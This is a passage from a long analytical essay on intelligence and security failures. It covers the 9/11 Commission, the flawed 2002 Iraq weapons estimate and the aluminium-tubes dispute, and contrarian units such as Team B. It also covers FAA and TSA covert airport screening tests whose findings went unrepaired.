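The Commission could issue subpoenas, though its leaders, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, write in *Without Precedent* that they got the access they needed without drawn-out legal battles. Its staff used documents to establish who knew what. The Commission's notes cite audits of the CIA's databases, which helped investigators check what individual officials had read about Mihdhar. Records also showed where people had been mistaken at the time. On 29 August 2001 an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator that he could not join the search for Mihdhar because she thought the rules prevented her from sharing the intelligence, but the NSA had approved passing it to criminal investigators the day before.

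The Commission could do little where nobody had kept a record. The FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, said that Attorney General John Ashcroft had told him he did not want to hear about terrorist threats. Ashcroft denied it, and the two other people at the briefing supported his account. The Commission wrote that it could not resolve the dispute.

Secrecy also limited what the public could check. According to the National Archives, the staff's full study of aviation security first came out in January 2005, five months after the Commission closed. A version with fewer deletions followed in September.

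No document could show what would have happened if officials had acted differently. Falkenrath's review essay, *The 9/11 Commission Report*, praised the history but objected that the four failures the Commission named (imagination, policy, capabilities and management) did not explain how different policies could have prevented the attacks. Falkenrath had worked on homeland security in the Bush White House, so he was not a detached critic, but the Commission conceded much of his point, writing that "we cannot know whether any single step or series of steps" would have defeated the plotters. Clarke also admitted that his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had acted on it immediately.

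The closest thing to a comparison is the alert of December 1999. Jordan had arrested sixteen al-Qaeda terrorists, and an American customs agent had caught a man bringing explosives from Canada to attack Los Angeles airport. For a few weeks the agencies shared information widely and the public was watchful. The Commission took this as proof that the government could mobilise. The episode is weaker evidence that mobilising stops plots, because the arrests came first and set off much of the alert.

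The most specific evidence that a press release about Moussaoui's arrest might have stopped the attacks came from Ramzi Binalshibh, a captured plotter. He told interrogators that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had devised the plan, would have cancelled it if he had known of the arrest. But as The New York Review of Books pointed out, the government did not let the commissioners see how it held such prisoners or investigate how interrogators treated them, so they had little way to judge whether to believe him.

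## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and the reforms that followed

After September 11, critics faulted the intelligence agencies for failing to connect scattered clues. In October 2002 the agencies made the opposite mistake and inferred too much from their evidence, telling the president and Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003. Its inspectors, the Iraq Survey Group, found no biological agents, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

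The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) draws on more than 200 interviews and on the intelligence behind each judgment. *Case Study* is the Iraq chapter of the 2005 report by the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman. The commission also read articles from the president's daily intelligence brief, which the White House had refused to show the senators. The commission believed that analysts knew one another's views well enough, but that most of them held the same view, and that this was the problem.

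### An estimate written in nineteen days

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a subject. Officers of the National Intelligence Council manage the drafting, the agencies debate the text, and an agency that still disagrees can add a dissent. The process usually takes three to six months. Senators began asking for an estimate on Iraq on 9 September 2002, work started by 12 September, and the council printed the result on 1 October.

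To save time, the council's staff assembled the draft from existing papers. Analysts from the agencies discussed it in one all-day meeting, and the council skipped the usual reviews by colleagues and outside experts. Its vice chairman told the Senate Intelligence Committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. He may have been right about most outsiders, since other countries' intelligence services also believed Iraq had such weapons. But two agencies at the meeting disagreed with the rest about the main nuclear evidence.

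Most of the errors were already in the older papers, so haste explains them less well than it explains the missing reviews. But the council's drafters did strengthen some of the wording. Earlier assessments had said that Iraq could have biological weapons, whereas the estimate said that it "has" them. The committee found that the evidence supported a weaker claim, that Iraq could make chemical and biological weapons and might have kept some from before the 1991 Gulf War.

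### How missing evidence came to count as concealment

Analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons and lied to United Nations inspectors, and after the 1991 war the agencies discovered that its nuclear programme had been much larger than they had thought. The WMD Commission considered it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq was still hiding weapons. But over time the hypothesis became a presumption, and analysts began to require proof that Iraq did *not* have them.

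US intelligence agencies had little proof that Iraq did or did not have weapons of mass destruction. After inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on these weapons. Analysts and collectors assumed that people who denied the programmes existed were lying or ignorant, and valued those who confirmed them. Collectors were instructed to find out where Iraq was hiding its weapons and how many it was making, but never whether it had any.

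The estimate acknowledged that analysts were probably seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts because of the country's "vigorous denial and deception". A reader would take this as a warning that the programmes were larger than the estimate described. The estimate did not mention the other possible explanation, that there was little to see.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts are 80% sure a country has an active programme, and that such a programme would leave an unmistakable sign half the time. If they search and find no sign, they should be only 67% sure. If the country is so good at concealment that a programme would leave a sign only one time in ten, finding nothing should still lower their confidence slightly, to 78%. Good concealment can make an empty search almost uninformative, but it can't make it evidence for the programme.

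Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out a much better search. They found no sign that biological agents were being made at a vaccine institute that the estimate had listed as a production site. Many analysts decided that the inspectors were inexperienced and had been fooled by Iraq.

The presumption also spread through what the Senate committee called "layering", in which analysts built one judgment on another and left out the doubts. The estimate said that Iraq might have as much as 500 tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. Analysts inferred the recent growth from a judgment that Iraq had been moving chemical weapons between depots in spring 2002, and they based that judgment on a particular kind of tanker truck seen in satellite photographs. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards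 the view that Iraq had little left. Then a source code-named Curveball gave a made-up account of mobile factories for biological weapons, and these analysts reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

The agencies had red teams, devil's advocates and other forms of alternative analysis for challenging assumptions. The Senate committee found that they used none of these on the question of whether Iraq had active weapons programmes. It took this as a sign of how strongly the agencies presumed that Iraq did, since nobody had seen a need to challenge the idea.

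Both inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. But analysts told the WMD Commission that, with war approaching, they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. That is a defensible way to prepare soldiers, but the analysts did not say in the estimate that they had done this.

### The aluminium tubes

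The nuclear judgment depended chiefly on Iraq's attempt to buy metal tubes. In early 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was seeking 60,000 tubes made of a strong aluminium alloy, 7075-T6. International rules restricted such tubes because they can serve as rotors in a gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas very fast to separate out the form used in bombs. On 10 April a CIA paper stated that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program".

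The Department of Energy, which employs the government's main experts on enrichment, disagreed the next day. Its analysts thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for a practical centrifuge, and suggested they were meant for rockets. By 9 May they had found a match in an 81-millimetre artillery rocket that Iraq had long made at its Nasser factory. In 1996 Iraq had declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the factory held more than 66,000 tubes with the same alloy and dimensions as those it was now trying to buy.

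Over the following year the CIA wrote at least nine more papers on the tubes. Most of these went only to senior policymakers, so Energy's analysts could not see them. The estimate's drafters later gave several reasons for the centrifuge theory, and the Senate committee checked each one.

| Feature of the purchase | What the estimate's drafters inferred | What the Senate committee found |
|---|---|---|
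| Alloy | Dearer than a rocket needs | A common, cheap choice for rockets in many countries |
| Price of up to $17.50 a tube | A special national project | An American firm quoted $19.27 for similar tubes |
| Purchase through intermediaries | Concealment, as in Iraq's earlier nuclear purchases | Iraq also used front companies for goods it could buy legally |
| Size | Similar to two old centrifuge designs | Walls of 3.3 mm, against 1 mm in one of those designs, but an exact match for Iraq's rockets |
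| Very precise manufacture | Far beyond what rockets need | Tighter than usual for rockets, but looser than in Iraq's own centrifuge drawings |
| Pressure tests | Stress like that in a spinning rotor | Normal for rocket casings and not a known test for rotors |

The tubes' precision was the best argument that they were meant for centrifuges. American rocket engineers agreed that the tolerances were tighter than rockets needed, but said an inexperienced engineer copying someone else's rocket might well ask for them. Iraqis later gave the Iraq Survey Group a similar explanation, saying they had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate and to satisfy a demanding boss. The group also found that Iraq had accepted poorer tubes for the same rockets shortly before the war, which is some evidence that such high precision wasn't essential.

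CIA analysts answered other objections by arguing that Iraq would build what it could, even if the design was poor, and that it habitually bought more than it needed. All the agencies agreed that the tubes could work in a centrifuge after modification, though one Energy Department analyst thought them so unsuitable that, if Iraq really meant to make centrifuges from them, "we should just give them the tubes". The CIA analysts were too quick to infer that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges just because they could be used that way.

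Available information might have settled what the tubes were for. Iraq had copied its rocket from the Italian Medusa, which used tubes of the same alloy and size. According to the WMD Commission, a CIA officer proposed obtaining the Medusa's specifications, and in early September 2002 the agency turned him down because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA's main centrifuge analyst told the senators that he had asked a foreign government service about the rocket twice and learned nothing. The CIA did not get the specifications until well after the invasion.

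The CIA had its own tests done, in which a contractor spun the tubes at high speed. When the committee's staff asked the same analyst why he had not involved the Energy Department, he said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." According to an initial report in January 2003, there had been five tests, and one tube had run at 90,000 revolutions per minute for two hours. After questions from the Energy Department, the CIA corrected the number of tests to 31 and said that only one tube had run at that speed without visible damage, for 65 minutes. A working centrifuge would have to run at that speed continuously for years.

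### The contractors' one-day review

In September 2002, while the estimate was being prepared, the CIA asked a team of outside contractors for a technical opinion on the tubes. This appeared to be the independent check that the rest of the process lacked. The contractors received a stack of documents on 16 September and delivered their paper the next day. They concluded that the tubes suited centrifuge rotors and seemed inconsistent with rocket casings.

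The CIA supplied everything in the stack, including an analysis by the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The contractors did not ask to speak to anyone at the Center or the Energy Department. One of them had talked to Energy analysts earlier and had a tutorial on 81-millimetre rockets, but he said it had meant little to him at the time.

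The documents were enough for the contractors to judge whether the tubes might work in a centrifuge, but every agency already agreed on that. The agencies disagreed about whether rockets were a better explanation, and the contractors needed good data on rockets to assess this. According to Energy's analysts, nobody had given the contractors the figures for peak pressure inside a rocket motor. They decided that Iraq's pressure tests were too severe for a rocket, and counted this in favour of a centrifuge.

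The Army's analysis could not fill the gap, because the Center's analysts did not know the specifications of the Medusa or of Iraq's version. The Center's Iraq analyst had read none of Energy's papers and had heard of Energy's position only from the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, both of which rejected it. The Center's opinion then made the CIA more confident, and the contractors relied on it too. Three groups of experts agreed that the tubes were unsuitable for rockets, but much of their agreement came from the same mistake.

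A review of a one-sided file can be almost worthless even if the reviewers are honest and able. Suppose, for illustration, that experts who see only the file would conclude "centrifuge" 95% of the time if the tubes were for centrifuges, and 85% of the time if they were for rockets. If the experts conclude "centrifuge", a reader who thought the two uses equally likely should raise the probability of centrifuges from 50% to only about 53%. The Senate committee refused to count the exercise as a challenge to assumptions and called it an example of "collective rationalization".

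A red team can therefore lose its independence before it starts work if someone else chooses its documents. The contractors also had only one day and no contact with the dissenters. Those two limits would have been easy to remove, since the estimate was not due for another two weeks and the Energy Department's experts had been writing about the tubes for seventeen months.

### The reforms of 2004 and after

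According to the Arms Control Association, the WMD Commission told President Bush that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments. In Britain, Lord Butler's review of July 2004 found that assessors had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and then tended to overcorrect. Their worst-case estimates lost their qualifications and became the accepted view. Butler saw a case for structured challenge by devil's advocates or red teams.

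The US Congress made such challenge a legal duty in December 2004, when the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act became law. Section 1017 requires the new Director of National Intelligence to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red-team analysis'". Agencies must do this only "as appropriate". That qualification is sensible, because routine papers don't all need a red team, but it leaves much to the judgment of officials, none of whom had thought a challenge appropriate in 2002.

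The Act also separated the job of running the CIA from that of coordinating all the intelligence agencies. One person had held both, and the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA had abused this position by keeping information from the other agencies. After the change, an agency that disagreed with the CIA no longer had to take its case to the head of the CIA.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the new director's office issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets standards for analysts' written work. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainties, and separate evidence from assumptions and judgments. The revised directive also requires "analysis of alternatives", a systematic evaluation of competing hypotheses. These rules address the specific faults of the Iraq estimate. Under them, a paper on the tubes would have had to set out the rocket explanation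 and identify what evidence would distinguish it from the centrifuge explanation.

The directive also requires agencies to grade samples of their own papers against the standards. A grader can check whether a paper discusses an alternative, but it is much harder to check whether the analyst took the alternative seriously or whether reading about it changed a policymaker's mind. Good grades would therefore be evidence that agencies follow the standards, but rather weak evidence that another estimate like the one on Iraq has become less likely.

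The WMD Commission supported formal red teams and wanted them "licensed to be troublesome", but called alternative analysis "at best, an incomplete solution". Red teams usually start work after analysts have reached a judgment and interpreted each piece of evidence to fit it. The commission wanted analysts to test alternatives against every new piece of evidence as it came in. They would then have tested other explanations for the aluminum tubes in spring 2001, before the CIA had defended its view in a dozen papers.

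Some practical changes came sooner. In September 2004 the CIA began to describe its human sources more fully in its reports, so that analysts could better judge how far to trust them. The National Intelligence Council brought the officers who handle sources into the drafting of estimates from the start. These changes probably had a better chance of catching a fabricator like Curveball than a red team would, because a red team would read the same reports and believe them too. They might still not have been enough, because CIA analysts learned of some problems with Curveball before the war and went on believing him.

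The Senate committee had reason to be cautious about reform. It noted that earlier inquiries, including one into the failure to foresee India's 1998 nuclear tests, had identified many of the same weaknesses, and that the agencies had still not fully dealt with them.

### Team B and Israel's review department

The United States had already tried a large outside challenge to its estimates. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let a panel under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes examine the intelligence on Soviet strategic aims and write a competing assessment. The panel, Team B, rightly criticized the official estimates for mirror-imaging, which had also affected the Berlin crisis games. But several of its own estimates were far too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have built about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number.

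Team B also made the mistake that analysts would later make over Iraq. It found no sign that the Soviet navy had deployed a way of detecting submarines without using sound, yet suggested that it might have. Bush's staff had deliberately chosen panel members with a darker view of Soviet intentions, so the exercise could correct an estimate that was too mild but was unlikely to correct one that was too alarming. The WMD Commission named this as Team B's flaw and wrote that contrarian groups must do more than take a harder line. A Team B for Iraq, chosen in the same way, would probably have called the estimate too cautious.

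In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise, although Israeli military intelligence had plenty of warning signs. The service had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel. Afterwards the service set up a small permanent review department, usually called the devil's advocate unit, to argue against its own assessments.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people. That November, *The New York Times* reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack more than a year before the attack and considered it beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023, an intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed her warning as imaginary. In its own inquiries, published in February 2025, the Israeli military blamed a long-standing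 belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war.

The attack shows that a standing contrarian unit cannot guarantee against surprise, but one failure is weak evidence of how useful such a unit is in other years. The unit may have prevented mistakes that nobody noticed. Such a unit can fail because its members share the common belief, or because commanders read its papers and carry on as before. Better recruits might help with the first problem but would not help with the second. The July warning came from an analyst who was not a devil's advocate, and a superior rejected it.

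### When a dissent changes a decision

The Iraq estimate contained more dissent than people usually assume, and the three dissenting agencies were closer to the truth than the majority. The Energy Department rejected at length the theory that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau also rejected it and saw no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Air Force doubted that Iraq's small drones were mainly for spreading biological agents.

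The Energy Department's dissent had less effect than it might have because the department still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. Its analysts based that judgement on other evidence, including purchases of magnets and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium from Niger. INR considered the Niger reports highly dubious, and the agencies later withdrew them because they rested on forged documents. A policymaker counting votes would have seen every agency but one agree that the programme was restarting, even though the best-qualified agency had rejected the main evidence for it.

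The dissent was also slow to reach senior officials. Tenet, still the CIA's director, testified that he first heard of the dispute over the tubes in mid-September 2002, about a year and a half after it began. Until then he could have given the president only the CIA's view. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA later told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed, but gave them a reason to ignore the dissent by adding that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* recounts that administration officials cited the tubes in public and played down the disagreement.

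In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration about its weapons. CIA analysts complained in a review titled "U.S. Analysis" that Iraq had not explained the tubes or admitted seeking uranium from Niger. The review went to the president before INR or the Energy Department could comment. An INR analyst protested by e-mail, but talking points written a week later still left out both agencies' views. An Energy analyst replied to the INR analyst that the administration would "ultimately look foolish" over the tubes and Niger.

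By early 2003 the dissenters had better evidence. IAEA inspectors found 13,000 finished rockets at the Nasser factory and traced the paperwork behind each change in the tubes' specifications. On 7 March IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that there was no evidence Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. The CIA rejected the IAEA's conclusions, and the invasion began less than two weeks later.

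It is hard to say what would have happened if officials had accepted the dissents. Senator Pat Roberts, the Republican who chaired the Senate committee, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received accurate intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. But the dissents covered the nuclear programme and the drones, and no agency disputed the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so accepting them would not have been enough to make the intelligence accurate. Nobody had seriously considered that Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his stocks to get sanctions lifted but stayed vague about it to look strong. The WMD Commission doubted that considering this possibility would have changed the analysts' minds.

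The estimate therefore failed in two ways that need different remedies. On the tubes, the right answer was in print by May 2001, and another red team would only have given the CIA one more opinion to dismiss. Energy's analysts needed an official with authority over both agencies to make the two compare their evidence and settle the question before the estimate went out. On chemical and biological weapons, no office was defending the right answer, and a red team might at least have written it down.

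## Covert tests that keep finding the same failures

The argument over Iraq's aluminium tubes lasted nearly two years, partly because each side could explain away the other's evidence. The results of covert airport tests are harder to dispute. American testers have reported high failure rates since the 1990s, and managers have usually accepted their findings, but later testers have often found the same weaknesses.

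### The aviation authority's red team

The FAA set up its red team in 1990, after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, and disbanded it after September 11. The team had four to eight members at a time, who tried to get simulated weapons and bombs past security at airports in the United States and abroad. Airlines ran the checkpoints then, and the FAA's local field offices also tested them, under rules meant to be fair to the airlines. A field tester had to put the simulated bomb in an uncluttered bag, where the X-ray operator could easily see it. The red team instead hid its devices among ordinary luggage, as a terrorist might.

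Bogdan Dzakovic joined the team in 1995 and led many of its missions. In *Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic* (2003), he told the 9/11 Commission that the team had breached security "up to 90% of the time". He said that in 1998, when a field office reported that an airport caught 90% of test objects, the red team would find that it caught about 10%. His own team got through the computer-controlled doors of one major airport on about 85% of its attempts.

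A month after the attacks, Dzakovic complained to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures from federal whistleblowers. He alleged that FAA managers had suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated and confirmed that the team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence, and the inspector general's own undercover tests after September 11 also produced many failures (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2002). These findings support Dzakovic's general account, but neither office published figures that would confirm his 90%.

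In a letter to the president, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003) concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team, endangering the public. But the inspector general found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up, and the investigation did not fully substantiate several of Dzakovic's specific charges.

Dzakovic was right, for example, that the team had put 31 simulated bombs into checked baggage at Frankfurt airport in 1996 and that screeners had missed all 31. After the first 13 misses the FAA paused to let the airlines improve, and after 18 more it stopped short of the 60 tests it had planned. Dzakovic testified that nobody had done anything about the failures, but the inspector general found that FAA staff had trained the screeners with X-ray pictures of the team's own bags and had pressed the German government for more layers of security. Managers had also expected poor results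 and wanted to use them to persuade Congress to pay for better detectors. They did not tell the red team any of this.

The evidence for Dzakovic's account of San Juan, Puerto Rico, is weaker. He said that an airline manager there remarked in 1998, "When it gets this busy, we can't do security". He also said that the red team's manager, Leo Boivin, ordered him to stop testing and leave the remark out of his report. The colleague who spoke to the airline manager could not recall the remark. Boivin denied giving the order, and the team returned to San Juan in each of the next three years, although Dzakovic said the return visits were for different kinds of test. The airline had supposedly failed to unload a suitcase at San Juan, but the suitcase had never left Miami.

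Neither side was neutral. Dzakovic had lost his job leading tests and had a retaliation complaint pending. He had taken his concerns to the same inspector general before the attacks, without result, so that office had its own conduct to defend.

The Special Counsel wrote that the outcome for aviation security was the same whether managers had suppressed the findings or neglected them. That is true for passengers, but suppression and neglect call for different remedies. Suppression is a reason to protect testers and let them report outside the agency, while neglect calls for tracking each finding until somebody fixes the problem, which the FAA's headquarters did not do.

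### The advance notices of 1999

By 1999 the team's domestic work was mostly testing the CTX, a machine that scans checked bags for explosives. According to Dzakovic, the results were so poor by August that his boss ordered the team to stop arriving unannounced and to notify the FAA's local office a couple of days ahead. On his first two missions under this order, both airports detected every test object. He then stopped giving notice, and the detection rates fell back to their usual low level.

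This is one tester's testimony about two trips. Boivin confirmed the order but gave a different reason, saying that testers had been flying to airports and finding the machine broken or nobody on duty who could operate it. He therefore had them ask the local FAA manager first, without giving the date or time of the test. Several team members supported his account. The local managers worked for the FAA and did not run the machines, so one of them would have had to pass the warning on to the people who did.

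The inspector general compared the team's results before and after August 1999 and found that the failure rate had risen slightly. That counts against a plot to improve the numbers, or at least a successful one. Dzakovic replied that most testers had ignored the order, that an acting manager soon cancelled it, and that the team had meanwhile switched to objects that were harder to recognise. The inspector general accepted that compliance had been inconsistent, but also found that Dzakovic had taken part in missions with 100% detection before the order and in one with a failure just after it.

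If Dzakovic is right about compliance and the harder objects, a comparison of averages could easily miss a large effect from the warnings. Suppose, hypothetically, that screeners catch 20% of test bombs without warning and 90% with it. If testers give warning for one test in ten, the average rises to 27%. If harder objects then cut unwarned detection to 12%, the average falls back to about 20%, and the warnings appear to have had no effect. Comparing trips with and without notice would have been more informative, although it might still have been inconclusive with so few confirmed notices.

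Better evidence about leaked tests came twenty years later from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency that took over airport screening after September 11. Local officials and visiting teams from headquarters ran the same test scenarios. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, analysed about 12,000 of these tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of fiscal year 2018. At checkpoints, the headquarters teams recorded lower detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap was wider than the TSA's limit for treating the results as reliable.

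The auditors also saw how screeners could recognise a local test. At one airport, the official in charge stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener explained that the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test that the auditors watched. About 80 local teams assembled their own test bags, and some of the bombs were probably easier to spot, which may also explain some of the gap. The figures are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was.

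### Failure rates under the new agency

Admiral James Loy, who headed the TSA, wrote in February 2003 that "the days of the old FAA Red Team are gone". He dealt with the mismanagement by keeping all the team's former members out of covert testing, although the inspector general had blamed their managers.

The TSA and the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general have both tested airports since, and most of their failure rates are classified. The best-known figure was leaked by officials briefed on the inspector general's findings. Schneier (2015), in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*, reprints part of an ABC News report that undercover testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 95%. Fortune (2015) adds that one tester set off a metal detector, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to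 his back. In September 2015, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) classified the results of its checkpoint tests as secret.

The figure for 2017 is even less certain. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. Asked whether the rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark."

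*Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA’s Security Operations* (Bumgardner, 2019) is the official account to Congress of the four latest rounds, but it gives no rates. The table combines Bumgardner’s testimony with the leaks and the earlier programmes.

| Tests | Public result | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| FAA red team, 1990–2001 | High failure rates throughout; up to 90%, according to Dzakovic | Letters of correction to airlines and some fines, but no lasting improvement |
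| TSA, September 2002 to June 2007, more than 20,000 tests | Weaknesses at airports of every size | Action on 25 of 43 recommendations |
| Inspector general, checked baggage, 2014 | No better than in 2009 | Four of five recommendations closed by June 2019 |
| Inspector general, checkpoints, 2015 | 67 failures in 70 tests (leak) | The only recommendation closed |
| Inspector general, checkpoints at 20 airports, 2017 | More than half failed, perhaps about 80% (leak) | One of eight recommendations closed by June 2019 |
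| Inspector general, access to secure areas at nine airports, 2019 | Human and procedural weaknesses | None of six recommendations closed after four months |

A fall in the failure rate from 95% to about 80% would not show that checkpoints had improved, because the later figure is vague and the two rounds may have used different objects and methods. GAO pointed out that the TSA's own 20,000 tests could reveal weaknesses but could not measure how an airport usually performed, because the agency had not chosen the times and checkpoints at random.

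The baggage tests are the strongest official evidence that failures persist. The inspector general examined the same screening operation in 2009 and 2014 and found no improvement, although the TSA said it had spent $540 million on baggage-screening equipment and $11 million on training between those years.

### Nine vulnerabilities and a missing deadline

GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) traced what happened to 43 recommendations that the TSA's testers made between March 2003 and June 2007. The office in charge of screening had acted on 25. For the other 18, it had either done nothing or taken steps whose connection to the problem was unclear, and it had not systematically recorded its reasons for doing nothing. Nobody ran follow-up tests to see whether the 25 actions had worked.

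The TSA's process for fixing the problems that tests found also kept failing in much the same way. In 2003 Loy had reported a system for tracking recommendations, but in 2008 GAO found that neither the testers nor the screening office had a systematic way to track them. The department then promised a database. In 2015 the TSA reviewed its procedures and decided that they still did not make anyone accountable enough for closing vulnerabilities. It set up a new Security Vulnerability Management Process to bring the relevant offices together.

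The testers submitted nine vulnerabilities to this process, three of them directly about checkpoints or checked baggage. By September 2018, the process had not formally resolved any of them. The TSA had closed one after two years because the responsible office had changed its policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years. Three of these had waited four, five and seven months for the TSA to name an office to lead the repair. The TSA blamed the delays on changes of leadership and staff, and on the number of offices that some repairs involved. The testers did help with interim measures, such as guidance for explosives specialists who had been using screening equipment incorrectly.

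In June 2019 GAO reported that the TSA's process had still not closed any of the nine vulnerabilities. By then the TSA had begun to change the rules. According to GAO's status page, a committee must now name an owner and set a plan within 60 days of receiving a vulnerability. Each vulnerability has a senior sponsor and is reviewed every quarter, and cases that miss their milestones go to a body that includes the head of the agency.

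GAO made nine recommendations of its own in 2019 and listed all nine as implemented as of June 2026. It closed the recommendation about deadlines because the TSA had written deadlines into its rules. That is progress after sixteen years without them, but the status page does not show how many vulnerabilities have been repaired since or how many deadlines have been met.

Military networks have a similar record. In 2012 the Defense Department's inspector general found that organisations had not repaired some of the faults that cyber red teams had identified. Its follow-up audit of March 2020 found that they still did not consistently repair such faults, including some from the earlier audit, or list the unrepaired ones in the plans meant to schedule repairs. It also found that the department had not put any organisation in charge of overseeing the red teams and matching their work to the department's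 priorities.

### Why findings go unrepaired

In all these programmes, the people who found a fault did not have the job of repairing it. FAA headquarters sent letters of correction directly to the airlines, and the field offices that were supposed to check on the repairs usually received neither the letters nor the replies. TSA testers said that before 2015 they had lacked the authority to make other offices help. Keeping the two jobs apart makes sense, because a team that repairs what it finds will end up testing its own work, but someone with authority over both offices then has to assign each repair and check that it happens.

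By law, the FAA could fine an airline only on the basis of tests that followed standard criteria known to the airline's screening contractor. The FAA decided that the red team's methods, which more closely resembled a real attack, went beyond those criteria, so it could not use the results to fine airlines.

Without deadlines, a slow repair process becomes a permanent backlog. Under Little's law, the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case stays open. Nine vulnerabilities in roughly three years is about three a year. If each takes two and a half years to close, seven or eight will be open at any time, close to the eight that GAO found. If each took six months, the backlog would be one or two. Doubling the findings without speeding up repairs would double the backlog.

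Secrecy removes much of the outside pressure to fix failures. The inspector general's classified reports go to congressional committees, but passengers and most journalists never see a failure rate. The 2015 leak led the Secretary of Homeland Security to move the TSA's acting head to another post "effective immediately", but another round of failures followed two years later. Secrecy also has a justification, because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers until somebody repaired them. It would be safer to publish only how many findings are overdue and for how long.

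Some fixes are also expensive or unpopular. By Bumgardner's figures, the TSA screens about two million passengers a day, so a procedure that adds thirty seconds per passenger would take up nearly 17,000 hours of their time daily. GAO acknowledged that the TSA has to weigh cost and customer service against security, and that some recommendations may not be worth carrying out. Bumgardner, however, said that the TSA had to put security first, even though limits on expedited screening might annoy the public.

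The TSA seems to act more readily when the remedy is training. According to HSToday's summary of another GAO review, covert tests and reports of new threats led the TSA to identify 62 risks between May 2015 and June 2019 that might call for a change in training. It made changes for 56 of them. It also changed some procedures. After analysing test results in early 2016, it tried out a rule that passengers take large electronic devices out of their bags for X-ray, and threat detection improved at the trial airports. The TSA clearly responded to its tests, but HSToday's count covers only changes to training, which may not have improved screening at the checkpoint.

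The Council on Foreign Relations argues that an agency that runs a red-team test and ignores the results can do far worse than if it had not tested at all. This could be true if having a testing programme reassures people who never learn its results. But the claim seems too strong for the FAA's red team, whose ignored findings later helped investigators show how badly the system had worked.

### Expert testers and ordinary attackers

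The TSA usually responds to a bad result by saying that its testers are especially good. At a 2013 House hearing that ABC News later quoted, John Pistole, then head of the TSA, called them "super terrorists" and said they knew the screening protocols exactly and could conceal items in ways that even the best terrorists could not.

A failure rate in tests is different from the chance that a real attack succeeds. Suppose a checkpoint misses 95% of the devices hidden by expert testers and 40% of those hidden by amateurs. If one attacker in ten is as good as the testers and the rest are amateurs, about 46% of attacks would get past the checkpoint. The danger to passengers also depends on how many people try and on the other defences, since the TSA counts the checkpoint as one of about 20 layers of security.

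Harder tests can also hide progress. TSA officials told GAO that they did not want airports to pass every test, because that would mean the tests were too easy. If testers make the tests harder whenever screeners get better, the failure rate can stay high for years while security improves. A persistently high failure rate is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than a specific fault that testers find again years after managers learned of it.

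Pistole's reply about inside knowledge does not explain every failure, such as when an officer misses a bomb taped to a man's back after the metal detector has sounded. Attackers can also learn a good deal about the protocols by flying often and watching. Dzakovic had the opposite complaint, that the TSA's tests resembled an audit and did too little to imitate terrorists.

Much of this disagreement comes from using one set of tests both to find weaknesses and to measure performance. Testers need to keep changing their methods to find weaknesses, but measuring performance requires repeating the same test. In March 2020 the TSA began a separate programme, Index Testing, to measure performance. Specially trained teams carry standard objects through a nationally representative sample of airports, and the TSA compares detection rates over time. Unless it publishes the rates, outsiders still won't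 be able to tell whether screening has improved.

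## How rules and scope limit security testers

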